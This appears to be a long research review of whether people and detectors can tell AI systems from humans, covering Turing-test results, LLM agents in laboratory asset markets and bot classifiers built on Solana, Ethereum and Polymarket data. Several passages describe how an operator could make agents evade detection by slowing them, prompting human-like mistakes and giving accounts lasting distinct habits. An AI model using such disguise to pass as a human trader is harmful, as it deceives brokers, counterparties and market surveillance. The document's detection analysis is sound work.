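In the simplest test, a judge chats with one partner and says whether it is human. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players held two-minute chats. They guessed correctly 68 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent when the partner was a bot. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) gave judges five minutes. Judges called OpenAI's GPT-4 human in 54 per cent of chats, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows keyword rules, in 22 per cent.

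Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen then used the three-party design, which is closer to Turing's own. The judge chats with a person and a machine side by side, knowing that there is one of each, and picks the one they think is human. Their results appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. The five-minute version had 126 student and 158 online participants (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*).

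| Machine | Instructions | Share of games in which judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a detailed character | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Play a detailed character | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Told only about the test | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Told only about the test | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Told only about the test | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 played an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, judges correctly identified the human only 27 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right about 50 per cent of the time, so the judges could evidently perceive some difference between the machine and the person, but they tended to mistake the machine for the human.

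Most judges made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings. They tended to choose as the human the partner who made small typing errors, didn't know things, or answered directly without sounding formal. An AI can easily imitate all of these traits if instructed to. The students did slightly better than the online participants. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* attributes this to shared knowledge, such as details of the campus.

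Even with more time, judges don't seem to identify machines reliably. In a follow-up with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute chats, judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games and ELIZA in 17 per cent. GPT-5's score was lower than GPT-4.5's, but the model and the time limit had both changed, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

A Finnish test from September 2026 examined whether a smaller language and culture would help judges recognise the machine. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) had predicted that judges would beat chance. In 36 games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy when they decided could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 69 per cent, so the result is weak evidence that they had no skill.

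Speech may still be harder to fake. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that people judging spoken dialogues were right 73 per cent of the time. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45 per cent, and the best reached 63 per cent.

### Reading the transcript

A compliance officer who reviews an account after the event can't question the trader behind it. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, studied judges who also couldn't ask questions, using 500 transcripts of earlier one-to-one chats, half with people and half with machines. In the displaced test, 109 students each read 50 transcripts and judged whether each chat had been with a person or a machine. In the inverted test, language models did the judging.

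The original judges, who had asked the questions, were right 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 48.6 per cent for the readers and 36.4 per cent for GPT-4. Some of the gap between the judges and the readers may reflect who took part, since the judges came from social media and the readers were psychology students. But both groups were good at spotting ELIZA, and the readers did much worse on the best GPT-4 character, which they called human 78 per cent of the time.

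Readers and models gave similar reasons for their judgements. They took "unnatural" answers as a sign of a machine, and plausible answers and an informal tone as signs of a person. Many readers said they began by looking for formal language and correct grammar, then came to distrust too much slang. Readers' accuracy rose a little as they went on, though nobody told them whether their guesses were right.

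Newer models are much better judges. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) had automated judges pick the human in each of 557 pairs of transcripts from the three-party test. The people who had held the conversations were right in 55 per cent of these pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 76 per cent, and GPTZero, a commercial detector based on the statistics of word choice, scored 89 per cent.

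When the machine had been told to play a character, accuracy fell from 69 to 40 per cent for people and from 96 to 59 per cent for Claude. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. But GPTZero scored only 59 per cent on ELIZA, which Claude and GPT-5.5 identified every time. GPTZero had learned to recognise text from modern language models, and ELIZA's text is different. The best judges were also newer than the machines in these transcripts and may have been trained on similar text.

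Accuracy on pairs is equivalent to an AUROC, which can make a detector look better than it is in practice. If GPTZero's scores for humans and machines formed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89 would mean that it caught only about 29 per cent of machines at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Its measured accuracy on single transcripts was 77 per cent.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?* summarises 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The tasks were describing a picture, associating one word with another, holding a conversation, naming a scene's main colour, listing objects in it, and choosing where to look. On many of these tasks, the human judges' accuracy was close to chance.

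Word association is perhaps the closest of the six to trading, because a single word, like a single order, gives little evidence of who sent it. Human judges recognised 47 per cent of the machines' words as machine-generated, while a simple trained classifier recognised 91 per cent. The 91 per cent is the classifier's sensitivity and doesn't show how many people it wrongly flagged. Still, it suggests that short, dull responses can contain statistical traces that people don't notice.

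In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, an earlier version of the same research by Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), people who read finished conversations did little better than chance at telling humans from machines. Judges who could question a person and GPT-3.5 directly were right every time, partly because they could ask about age and family. The advantage of direct questioning did not last in the later tests with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which were better models and had been given a character to play.

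### People mistaken for machines

Judges also mistake real people for machines, which researchers call the confederate effect. The name comes from the Loebner Prize, a Turing test contest in which the hidden humans were known as confederates. The 2003 contest had two confederates, and two judges rated each one as "definitely a machine".

The effect is also large in newer experiments. The table shows results from Jones and colleagues' one-to-one chats, Rathi and colleagues' transcripts and Zhang and colleagues' conversations. The last column is the likelihood ratio of a "machine" verdict, which is the third column divided by the second.

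| Who judged | People called machines | Machines called machines | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a live chat, against GPT-4 | 33% | 46% | 1.4 |
| People reading finished conversations | 34% | 47% | 1.4 |
| Students reading the 500 transcripts | 42% | 39% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 reading the same 500 transcripts | 65% | 38% | 0.6 |

A likelihood ratio of 1.4 is very weak evidence. If 1 per cent of a broker's customers were agents, a "machine" verdict from a judge with that ratio would raise the probability that a customer was an agent to about 1.4 per cent. If the ratio is below 1, taking the verdict at face value is misleading, because a "machine" verdict makes it slightly less likely that the customer is a machine.

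The effect follows from the cues judges use. A judge who expects people to be chatty, careless and a little ignorant will suspect anyone terse, precise and well informed of being a machine, including many professional traders.

### Guessing in markets and games

Researchers seem to have run very few experiments, if any, in which traders had to say whether a counterparty was a program. In 2011, *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems* reported that there was little research on markets mixing people and robots. There is now enough for a survey, *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, but most of it addresses other questions. For instance, *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets* (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2015) studied how expecting algorithms changes the way people trade.

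Research on economic games has a similar gap. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had people play repeated games of cooperation and betrayal against GPT-5.2, and Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had them bargain with a person or an AI agent. Both studies were designed to measure how people treat an AI partner, not whether they can recognise one. The closest result comes from *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), which used five economic games. Players who didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding for the other side behaved much as they did towards people. They may have assumed that the partner was human, or seen no reason to act differently until they knew.

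*Turing Trade* (Farfel and Conitzer, 2012) combined a market with a Turing test, but the judges did the trading. Several judges questioned a hidden partner, which did not trade, and bet against one another on whether it was human.

A proper experiment could use a laboratory market like Vernon Smith's, with people and programs trading anonymously. The experimenter would have to decide whether to give each trader a lasting label, such as "Trader 7", so that participants could study that trader's habits, as a broker can. Without labels, participants would be judging single trades, as on most exchanges, and could hardly do better than chance.

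Participants would need a reason to guess carefully. In *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), the judge and the hidden human both received a bonus when the judge was right. This gave the human a reason to help the judge. Few real traders have such a reason, so a market version should also include people who are paid only for their trading.

Researchers would do better to ask participants for a probability than for a yes or no, and to pay them under a rule that rewards honest answers. One such rule pays a dollar minus the square of the error. A participant who is 70 per cent sure that Trader 7 is a machine can expect to earn 79 cents by saying 70 per cent, but only 70 cents by claiming to be certain.

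Burns's objection applies here too. If the programs answer in a millisecond or always trade round lots, participants will learn to spot only those signs. Some programs should therefore trade at human speed and in human sizes, and some should be AI agents told to trade like people. Comparing participants who get feedback with others who get none would show whether the quick learning in the chart game carries over to traders. Testing both novices and surveillance staff would address the question of skill that Kashyap left open.

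The experiment would also need nearly 800 independent guesses to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true accuracy of 55 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Forty people judging the same twenty traders would make 800 guesses, but these would not be independent, because one clumsy program could raise everyone's score. The experiment would therefore need many different traders as well as many judges.

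## How the decisions of AI traders differ from those of people

An operator who wants an agent to pass for a person can slow it down, vary the size of its orders and run it through an ordinary phone app. But the agent still has to decide what to buy, what to pay and when to sell. If language models make those decisions differently from people, the decisions alone could reveal that the trader is an agent.

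To study how AI traders' decisions differ from people's, economists have put language models into laboratory markets originally designed for people. Real markets are poorly suited to this because nobody knows for certain what a share is worth or, usually, who is trading it.

### A share worth exactly 14

Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published the standard design in 1988. Traders repeatedly buy and sell a share, and anyone can work out its fundamental value, which is the price that its future payments justify. In a version several researchers have used with AI, each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each round, cash earns 5 per cent interest and each share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, averaging 0.7. After the last round, the experimenter buys back every share for 14.

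The fundamental value is therefore 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 in every round. Holding 14 units of cash earns 0.7 in interest, the same as the average dividend on a share, and both the cash and the share are worth 14 at the end. Paying 20 for a share makes sense only if the trader expects to sell it for more.

Speed gives no advantage, because all traders submit their orders before a computer picks the one price at which the most shares change hands. Suppose traders bid for two shares at 16 and three at 15, and others offer one at 14 and three at 15. At a price of 15, buyers want five shares and sellers will sell four, so four change hands. Only one would change hands at 14 and two at 16, so all trades happen at 15.

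Groups of people often produce bubbles in this market, with the price climbing far above the fundamental value and then usually collapsing. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran 19 such markets with 342 people. The average price was 31 and the highest was 102, although the screen showed the buy-back price of 14 throughout.

### Two studies with different answers

In a paper later titled *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Henning and colleagues then ran the same market with 20 copies of a single language model as the traders. They tested six models, each in three markets. The prompt closely followed the instructions given to people, and each agent could leave notes for itself between rounds.

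The study measured mispricing as the average squared gap between the price and 14. The square root of that figure, a typical gap, was 20.7 for the average human price, 0.7 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other four models had larger gaps, but all were far below the human figure. Grok-2 produced a small bubble and a crash. With GPT-3.5, the price rose steadily and never crashed, and trading almost stopped towards the end, when people usually trade more. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the price fell well below 14, further than in any of the human groups.

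Henning and colleagues also concluded that the models' strategies and results varied less than people's, though the evidence for this is weaker. They report how much the final portfolios of each model's copies varied, but give no matching figure for people. They do report forecast errors for the current round's price, which had a standard deviation of 8.7 among people and between 0.4 and 1.9 among the models. But prices swung much more in the human markets, which made them harder to forecast.

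In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested fourteen models in nearly the same market, and the agents seemed to behave far more like human traders. The agents showed the disposition effect, a tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. An agent was 1.6 to 5 percentage points more likely to be a net seller when the price was above what it had paid for its shares, depending on what else the analysis took into account.

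Sensible trading could also explain that result. Ouyang and Sui treated an agent's starting shares as if it had bought them for 14, their fundamental value. A trader who sensibly sold whenever the price rose above 14 would therefore often appear to be "selling winners". The effect persisted when they took the agents' own price forecasts into account, but this does not fully separate the two explanations.

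The disposition effect is weak evidence of whether a person or an AI agent runs a single account, because both show it and it can take many rounds to detect. If an account sells in 30 per cent of rounds when it has a loss and 34 per cent when it has a gain, a broker would need about 2,100 rounds of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

The agents also extrapolated, meaning they expected recent price movements to continue. In the analysis with the most controls, a 10 per cent price rise in the latest round raised their forecast of the return over the next ten rounds by about 4 percentage points. Price movements from four rounds back had almost no effect. The fundamental value stayed at 14, so a rise above that should have led them to expect a fall.

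Several market-wide patterns also matched those in human experiments. Prices tended to rise after rounds with more bids than offers, and trading volume was higher when the agents disagreed in their forecasts. A detector can't use these patterns to tell AI agents from people because they appear in both kinds of market.

### Why the studies disagree

| | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
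| Models | 6 | 14 |
| Traders in a one-model market | 20 copies | 20 copies |
| Rounds | 30 | 20 |
| Human markets for comparison | 19 | None |
| Role given in the prompt | Subject in a trading experiment | "Rational, profit-maximizing" participant |
| What the prompt says about value | Shares convert to 14 at the end | The value is exactly 14 at all times |
| Prices shown to the agent | History of earlier rounds | Last three rounds |
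| Permitted order prices | A set range each round | Any positive whole number |
| Typical gap from 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Typical gap from 14, GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |

The studies disagree partly because they used different standards. Henning and colleagues compared the models with people, who missed the right price by about 20, so a gap of 4 looked small. When Ouyang and Sui compared the agents' reasoning inside and outside bubbles, they counted any price above 14 as a bubble. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average price in the earlier experiment was 14.65, so the agents that Henning and colleagues called rational would often have been in a bubble by that definition. The most extreme model in the later study, Llama 3.1 70B, had a typical gap of 10.7, about half the human one.

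The results also depend on which models are tested. Six of the fourteen models in Ouyang and Sui's study kept the price within about 0.6 of 14, so the study's average combines models that produced almost no bubble with models that produced large ones. Llama 3.3 70B had one of the smallest bubbles, though it is a later version of the model that had the largest.

Neither explanation accounts for the last two rows of the table, where models with the same names deviated five or six times as far. The wording about value probably isn't the cause, since the errors were larger with the prompt that stated it more plainly. Agents that saw only three past prices may have given too much weight to the latest trend. Looser limits on order prices would also have let a bubble grow faster. The same model name can cover several versions released months apart, so the models themselves may have differed. Nobody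 seems to have rerun the market while changing one of these features at a time.

Chance may also have played a part. When Henning and colleagues mixed their six models, two of three markets stayed near 14 and the other had a clear bubble. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found similar variation in a different laboratory market, in which six agents forecast a price for 50 rounds and their forecasts determine it:

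price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects 5 per cent interest. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98, so an optimistic group is nearly right and has little reason to change its forecast.

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models. Some settled on a price of 60, and others produced bubbles much like those of people in the original experiment. In mixed markets, the same set-up could lead to a stable price in one run and repeated bubbles in another. Some of the most advanced models behaved sensibly in markets with only the same kind of model but began to follow trends when other agents did so.

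The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Even in Henning and colleagues' data, all six models on average expected the price to be higher ten rounds later. GPT-4o's forecast averaged 17 when the price averaged 15. A low, stable price would be some evidence that a laboratory market contained only AI traders, but a bubble would not show that it contained people. On a real exchange, where nobody knows the fundamental value, even a low, stable price would be hard to use as evidence.

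### Forecasts, trades and instructions

Ouyang and Sui found that their agents acted on their beliefs more than people do, a difference that does not depend on the price level. When an agent's forecast of the current round's return was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 5 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer. Stefano Giglio and colleagues had found in 2021 that human investors' portfolios responded only weakly to their stated expectations.

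Ouyang and Sui suggest that trading costs, inattention and procrastination hold people back but don't affect agents. They also point out that an agent writes its forecast first, and the language model then produces the orders from text that includes that forecast. If this explains the tight link between forecasts and orders, the link may be partly a product of the format, and an agent that never has to write down a forecast might not show it.

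The comparison is also uneven because the agents played a simple game, while the people were managing real savings. In Henning and colleagues' human markets, participants placed their orders and then gave their forecasts, so those data could provide a fairer test. A broker would face another difficulty because it sees what customers trade but not what they expect. It could ask them, or read an agent's notes if it hosts the agent.

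Instructions can greatly change how an agent trades. For each of twenty habits, Ouyang and Sui wrote one prompt that encouraged it and one that discouraged it. Their results appear to be average market prices, though the paper does not label the units. The figure was 17.0 without extra instructions, 22.3 with a prompt to chase trends, and 15.4 with a prompt to concentrate on fundamentals.

An operator could make the same model trade like an excitable amateur or a disciplined professional by adding a paragraph to its prompt. A broker that tests its detector on AI agents that imitate people should therefore prompt them to trade in different styles, and tell some of them to make human mistakes.

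### Copies that act alike

The combined trades of a group of accounts can reveal AI traders even when each account looks human. Suppose that after a certain piece of news, half of human traders buy and half sell, while copies of one model always buy. A single purchase only doubles the odds that the buyer is a copy. But if a broker already suspects that ten accounts have the same operator, and all ten buy, the odds that they are copies rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Evidence can also accumulate in this way across many trades from one account.

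This calculation assumes that people decide independently and are evenly split. If 80 per cent of them also buy on the news, the factor is only about 9. Customers who follow the same newsletter may also act alike. The broker must choose the ten accounts before it looks at their trades, as with the traits in a detector.

*Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration. Each of its markets had 15 agents and ran for 25 rounds. Five agents used Llama 3.1 8B, five used Qwen 2.5 7B and five used Mistral 7B, all small models that anyone can download. The agents differed in cash, shareholdings and goals, such as protecting capital or taking opportunities, and could not message one another.

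Li and Bandyopadhyay ran 30 markets in which the agents read, in round 5, that a company would issue new shares. This would ease its funding problems but increase the number of shares by about 30 per cent. In that round, all 41 orders from Mistral agents were to buy, and all 65 from Qwen agents were to sell. Llama agents placed 9 buy orders and 16 sell orders. The researchers repeated the announcement in three more sets of runs, and again every Mistral order was a buy and every Qwen order was a sell.

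They also ran markets with 15 copies of one model and counted orders in the three rounds from the announcement onwards.

| Agents in the market | Buy orders | Sell orders | Markets with orders on one side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Mistral | 159 | 0 | 30 of 30 |
| 15 Qwen | 0 | 215 | 30 of 30 |
| 5 of each model | 52 | 81 | 4 of 30 |

Some Mistral agents bought shares after this news, as a person might, and most did not trade at all in the announcement round. The signature appears only when someone compares the agents, and it remained when the copies were given different goals. In the original runs, Mistral agents told to protect their capital never traded on the announcement, while those told to take opportunities did so 26 times out of 41, but every trade by a Mistral agent was a purchase.

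Agents with the same model did not need to coordinate to act alike. Two active agents with the same model agreed 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 94.5 per cent if each had decided independently, with its model's usual tendency to buy or sell. They acted alike because they interpreted the same news in the same way, which is different from the collusion that learning algorithms can develop.

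The agents also gave a short reason for each order. Qwen's 65 sell orders had only 44 different reasons, and one appeared word for word 17 times. An exchange never sees these reasons, but a company that hosts the agents could search them for repeated wording.

Qwen's tendency to sell and Mistral's tendency to buy depend on the news and its wording, so a broker could not treat them as fixed traits. When a more positive follow-up message arrived in round 12, both models only bought. When the researchers removed the commentary from the original announcement and kept the facts, Qwen traded twice instead of 66 times, buying both times. In another event, a round of layoffs, adding explanations to the facts raised the share of Mistral agents that traded from 14 to 75 per cent.

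A larger test with six new events confirmed that the wording of a text affects which models trade. But when the researchers repeated the test with independently written texts, the wording shifted trading toward and away from the same models in only three of the six events. To use the signature, a broker might have to run suspected models on each day's news and compare their orders with its customers' orders.

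Li and Bandyopadhyay did not test people, so it is uncertain how often 15 people would all have taken the same side. Their models were also far less capable than those available in late 2026. The Ouyang and Sui experiment offers some support from larger models. Twenty copies of DeepSeek V3 had portfolios of identical value in every round, although this may only mean that they hardly traded.

AI traders that learn by trial and error may come to trade alike even if they start with different strategies. Using a theoretical model, Dou, Goldstein and colleagues proved in *The Limits of AI Trading* (2026) that under certain conditions such traders all converge on the same rule for how much to buy at each price. They call this "algorithmic herding". The human traders in the model also have private information, so two people who see the same price may place different orders.

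The proof requires that the programs keep experimenting, that their learning gradually settles down, and that changes in their collective behaviour have only a limited effect on prices. Dou and colleagues also show that profits per trader shrink towards zero as more traders use the shared rule. This gives operators a reason to make their agents differ from one another, even if nobody is trying to detect them.

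### Matching the average and matching the variety

Economists compared the choices of people and language models before they put the models into markets. In 2024, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues published *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, which used games about generosity, trust, risk and cooperation. In the dictator game, for example, a player receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) gives the size of the 2024 study's human sample as 88,595.

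The test compares a randomly picked choice by the model with one by a person to see which is more common among people. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that the model's choice was, on average, the more typical. A player that behaves very unlike a person can get the same result, so it doesn't show that the models are more human than people.

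Suppose the players in a dictator game can give only three amounts.

| Amount given | People | A model that always gives half |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 0% |
| A quarter | 20% | 0% |
| Half | 50% | 100% |

The model's choice is more typical than a random person's whenever that person gives less than half, so the model wins 50 per cent of the time and ties the other 50 per cent. One random person beats another only 31 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2). No player can score higher than the model, because it always gives the most common answer.

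That model would also be easy to detect. The total variation distance between its choices and people's is 0.5, so an examiner who knew both distributions could label a player correctly 75 per cent of the time from one choice. A program that gave nothing, a quarter or half in the same proportions as people would score only 31 per cent on the test, but no examiner could tell it from a person better than chance. Twenty copies of the first model would all give half, while twenty people would all do so in about one game in a million.

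Later research has repeatedly found this lack of variety. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) compared language models with people in laboratory markets and, according to *Machine Spirits*, the models varied too little. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that many models playing rock, paper, scissors reacted to a loss in the same way more than 60 per cent of the time, while people used several strategies. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a line of research in which models become more predictable as they become more capable. If that continues, better models could be easier to recognise as a group.

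A newer kind of model may remove this clue. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, tested decision models, which assign a probability to each available option instead of writing text. They repeated five of Mei and colleagues' games and measured how far the models' answers would have to move to match the human distribution. In the dictator example, 30 per cent of the answers would have to move by half of the money and 20 per cent by a quarter, so the average move across all answers would be 20 per cent of the money. The four leading decision models' answers were significantly closer to people's than ordinary language models' answers were in 79 of 80 comparisons, although the language models all scored higher on the Turing test.

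The same researchers used an earlier experiment in which applicants for call-centre work chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one at various wages. As the wage gap grew, the share of people choosing each job changed gradually, whereas language models tended to switch abruptly at a particular gap. If copies of such a model traded shares, many of their orders might cluster at the same price. About 25 to 30 per cent of the applicants also seemed to choose without paying attention, which most of the language models almost never did. Decision models reproduced the gradual change in people's choices but not this inattention.

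An operator could use a decision model to make a thousand accounts differ from one another as people do. But if the model drew every choice afresh from the human distribution, each account would behave like a different person from one day to the next. Real people have lasting habits. Ouyang and Sui, for example, cite evidence that an investor's disposition effect persists as market conditions change. To match human variety, the operator would have to give each account its own habits and keep them for as long as the broker could be watching.

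## Detecting bots from trading records

Most bot detectors measure simple things, such as how often an account trades and at what hours, rather than judging whether its decisions look human. Blockchains, the public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, are convenient for building detectors because anyone can download every transaction with its time, its fee and whether it succeeded. But a blockchain identifies each account, or wallet, only by an address, a long string of characters, and doesn't record who controls it. One person can have many addresses, and several people can share one.

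### Building a classifier on Solana

A large share of transactions fail on Solana, a blockchain with very low fees. In *Why Does My Transaction Fail?*, Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025) had to identify which accounts were bots before they could measure how far bots were responsible for the failures.

The researchers picked a random day from each week between August 2023 and July 2024. The 53 days contained 2.9 billion transactions from 12.7 million accounts. They labelled 200 randomly chosen accounts by hand, judging 96 to be human and 104 to be bots. They based the labels on how often each account traded, the gaps between its transactions, the programs it used and whether it played casino games.

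Next, they described every account with four numbers, called features: the average gap between its transactions, how much the gaps varied, its total number of transactions, and its average number of transactions per block, counting only blocks in which it was active. A block is a batch of transactions that the network processes together, and Solana produces about two a second.

The researchers used the 200 labelled accounts to train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort accounts by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the average gap is under a minute. Each tree is trained on a different random sample, and averaging the trees' results gives a probability that an account is a bot. The researchers accepted a label only if its probability was above 90 per cent, and left all other accounts as "unknown".

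| Label | Accounts | Transactions | Transactions per account | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 803,136 | 776 million | 966 | 58% |
| Human | 1,359,772 | 3.2 million | 2.3 | 6% |
| Unknown | 10,549,608 | 2,119 million | 201 | 50% |

The last row is the totals minus the labelled accounts. The classifier left 83 per cent of accounts unlabelled, and those accounts sent 73 per cent of the transactions.

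The accounts classified as human sent an average of only 2.3 transactions each in the 53 days. An account with two transactions has a single gap between them, which is hardly enough to show a pattern in its timing. In effect, the classifier separated accounts that traded constantly from accounts that hardly traded. It would probably misclassify a program that bought only one token a month as human.

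### What 96.9 per cent agreement means

To check the labels, Zheng and colleagues randomly picked 97 accounts classed as bots and 97 classed as human, and examined them by hand. They disagreed with the classifier on six, which they reported as an accuracy of 96.91 per cent. Three of the six were people who had traded very fast on a single day, and the other three were bots that traded slowly but steadily.

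The figure measures how often the classifier agreed with people who also relied heavily on trading frequency and the gaps between trades. If a bot trades slowly and irregularly, both are likely to label it human, and their shared mistake counts as a success. The researchers had some separate evidence from the programs and casino games, but no independent record of who or what ran each account.

If the labels were wrong for 10 per cent of the accounts in the check, the classifier's true accuracy was between 86.9 and 93.1 per cent, below the 96.9 per cent rate at which it agreed with the labels. The lower figure applies if the classifier repeated every labelling mistake and was also wrong about the 3.1 per cent of accounts where it disagreed with the labels. The higher figure applies if it was right in every disagreement.

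The 10 per cent is hypothetical but plausible. In *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain* (Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer, 2024), two people labelled 270 accounts on another blockchain, Ethereum. They disagreed on 31, or 11 per cent, and one of them must have been wrong each time.

The Solana check also left out the unknown accounts, which were presumably the hardest to classify. It therefore shows how often a label was right, but not what share of all bots the classifier found. If half of the unknown accounts were bots, the classifier found only about 13 per cent of all bots, even if every hand label in the check was correct.

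### What each feature reveals

The Solana classifier used only volume and the gaps between trades. Niedermayer and colleagues calculated 83 features for each Ethereum account, including one they called "sleepiness". They divided an account's history into two-day periods, found the longest gap in each, and averaged those gaps. The average is at least eight hours for a person who sleeps eight hours a night, but ten minutes for a program that trades every ten minutes. A program that trades once a day also has long gaps, so the feature only identifies bots that trade often.

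Another feature measures how evenly an account spreads its trades over the day. If *p*ₕ is the share of trades in hour *h*, the entropy is

−Σ *p*ₕ log₂ *p*ₕ.

An account that spreads its trades equally across all 24 hours of the day scores 4.6, while one that spreads them equally across only eight hours scores 3. The researchers found that high scores made their classifier more likely to label an account a bot.

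Each of these features has an innocent explanation.

| Feature | What suggests a bot | A person who may do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between trades | Very short or very regular | Someone trading through a price spike, or buying every payday |
| Hours of activity | No long break | Partners in different time zones who share an account |
| Volume | Thousands of trades | A full-time day trader |
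| Failed transactions | Many failures | Someone who keeps retrying on a congested network |
| Fees | Paying extra to go first | Someone rushing to buy a new token |
| Range of assets | Hundreds of markets | Someone placing tiny bets on everything |
| Trade size | Rarely a round number | Someone selling an entire balance |

Transactions often fail because bots are racing each other. An arbitrage bot tries to buy something in one market and sell it for more in another, and it can set the transaction to cancel itself if the profit disappears first. Because fees are so low, it can keep trying. A sniper bot tries to be first to buy a newly listed token. Zheng, Wan and colleagues found one purchase attempted 49 seconds before the market opened. But people's transactions fail too. The same researchers cite reports that up to 75 per cent of ordinary Solana transactions failed during a craze for joke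 cryptocurrencies.

The number of bets a trader makes can be weak evidence of automation. DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to ‘bot-like’ bettors* describes research on Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events using cryptocurrency. The researchers called some of the biggest players "bot-like" because of how many bets they made. But the top three wallets placed about 10,200 bets between them in a year, or about nine a day each, which a person could easily do. The wallets may well have been automated, but proving it would require other evidence, such as bets placed within a fraction of a second of a price change.

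### Known humans, known bots and no humans at all

In *Demystifying Solana Bots*, Zheng, Lo and colleagues (2026) avoided guessing which accounts were bots by taking 100 addresses from public rankings of each of two trading-bot services, Trojan and SolanaMevBot. They studied these addresses' 44 million transactions from October 2025 using clustering, which groups similar accounts without predefined categories.

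| | Niedermayer and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues, 2025 | Zheng and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain | Ethereum | Solana | Solana |
| Labelled accounts | 133 human, 137 bot | 96 human, 104 bot | 200 bot, no human |
| Source of labels | Two people and a tie-breaker | Researchers' judgement | Rankings of bot services |
| Features | 83, including sleep, fees and round numbers | Gaps and volume | Gaps, volume, success, fees and range of tokens |
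| Result | 83% accuracy | 96.9% agreement on confident labels | Four groups, with 42 addresses left over |

The Ethereum classifier scored 83 per cent, against 96.9 per cent for the Solana classifier, but its task was harder because it had to label every account, while the Solana classifier could leave some unlabelled. The Ethereum classifier detected 77 per cent of bots, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 12 per cent of humans. Where bots are rare, most of the accounts it flagged would therefore be human.

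The Ethereum accounts were also unusual. Niedermayer and colleagues labelled every account that sent a transaction in two consecutive blocks, a period of less than half a minute. An account that trades every minute is far more likely to appear in that time than one that trades once a month. Many of the bots were wallets that cryptocurrency exchanges use to collect deposits and move customers' money, rather than traders. The study classed an account as a bot if it had sent even one automated transaction.

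The 2026 Solana study has better evidence that its accounts used bots, although a customer of a trading-bot service may still choose some trades personally. It can't measure false positives, because it includes no human traders. Its most useful finding is that 102 of the 200 addresses fell into a slow group, with a median of about 48 transactions a day and an average success rate of 99.5 per cent. Their transactions failed less often than those of the accounts that the earlier Solana classifier had called human, so a detector that had learned to associate failure with bots would tend to miss these addresses.

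Fees were no more reliable as a sign of a bot. On Ethereum, a high maximum fee pushed the classifier towards "bot". On Solana, the typical slow bot paid 17 to 23 times as much per transaction as typical bots in the other three groups. The slow bots also mostly traded a changing mix of new tokens, while in two of the other groups almost every transaction involved the same token, a version of Solana's own currency.

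Zheng and colleagues repeated the exercise with addresses from February 2026. All 100 addresses from a service called Axiom resembled the slow group. Of 100 new SolanaMevBot addresses, 33 fitted none of the groups, compared with 38 of the original 100. The groups therefore remained broadly usable after four months, but they still left out about a third of that service's bots.

### How much of Polymarket is automated

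*How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by the blockchain data company Bitquery, uses a fixed rule instead of a trained classifier. Bitquery examined 1.65 billion trades by 2,347,464 Polymarket wallets from September 2025 to mid-August 2026. It counted a wallet as machine-run if, in any single month, the wallet placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one calendar day and had a median gap between orders of under 60 seconds.

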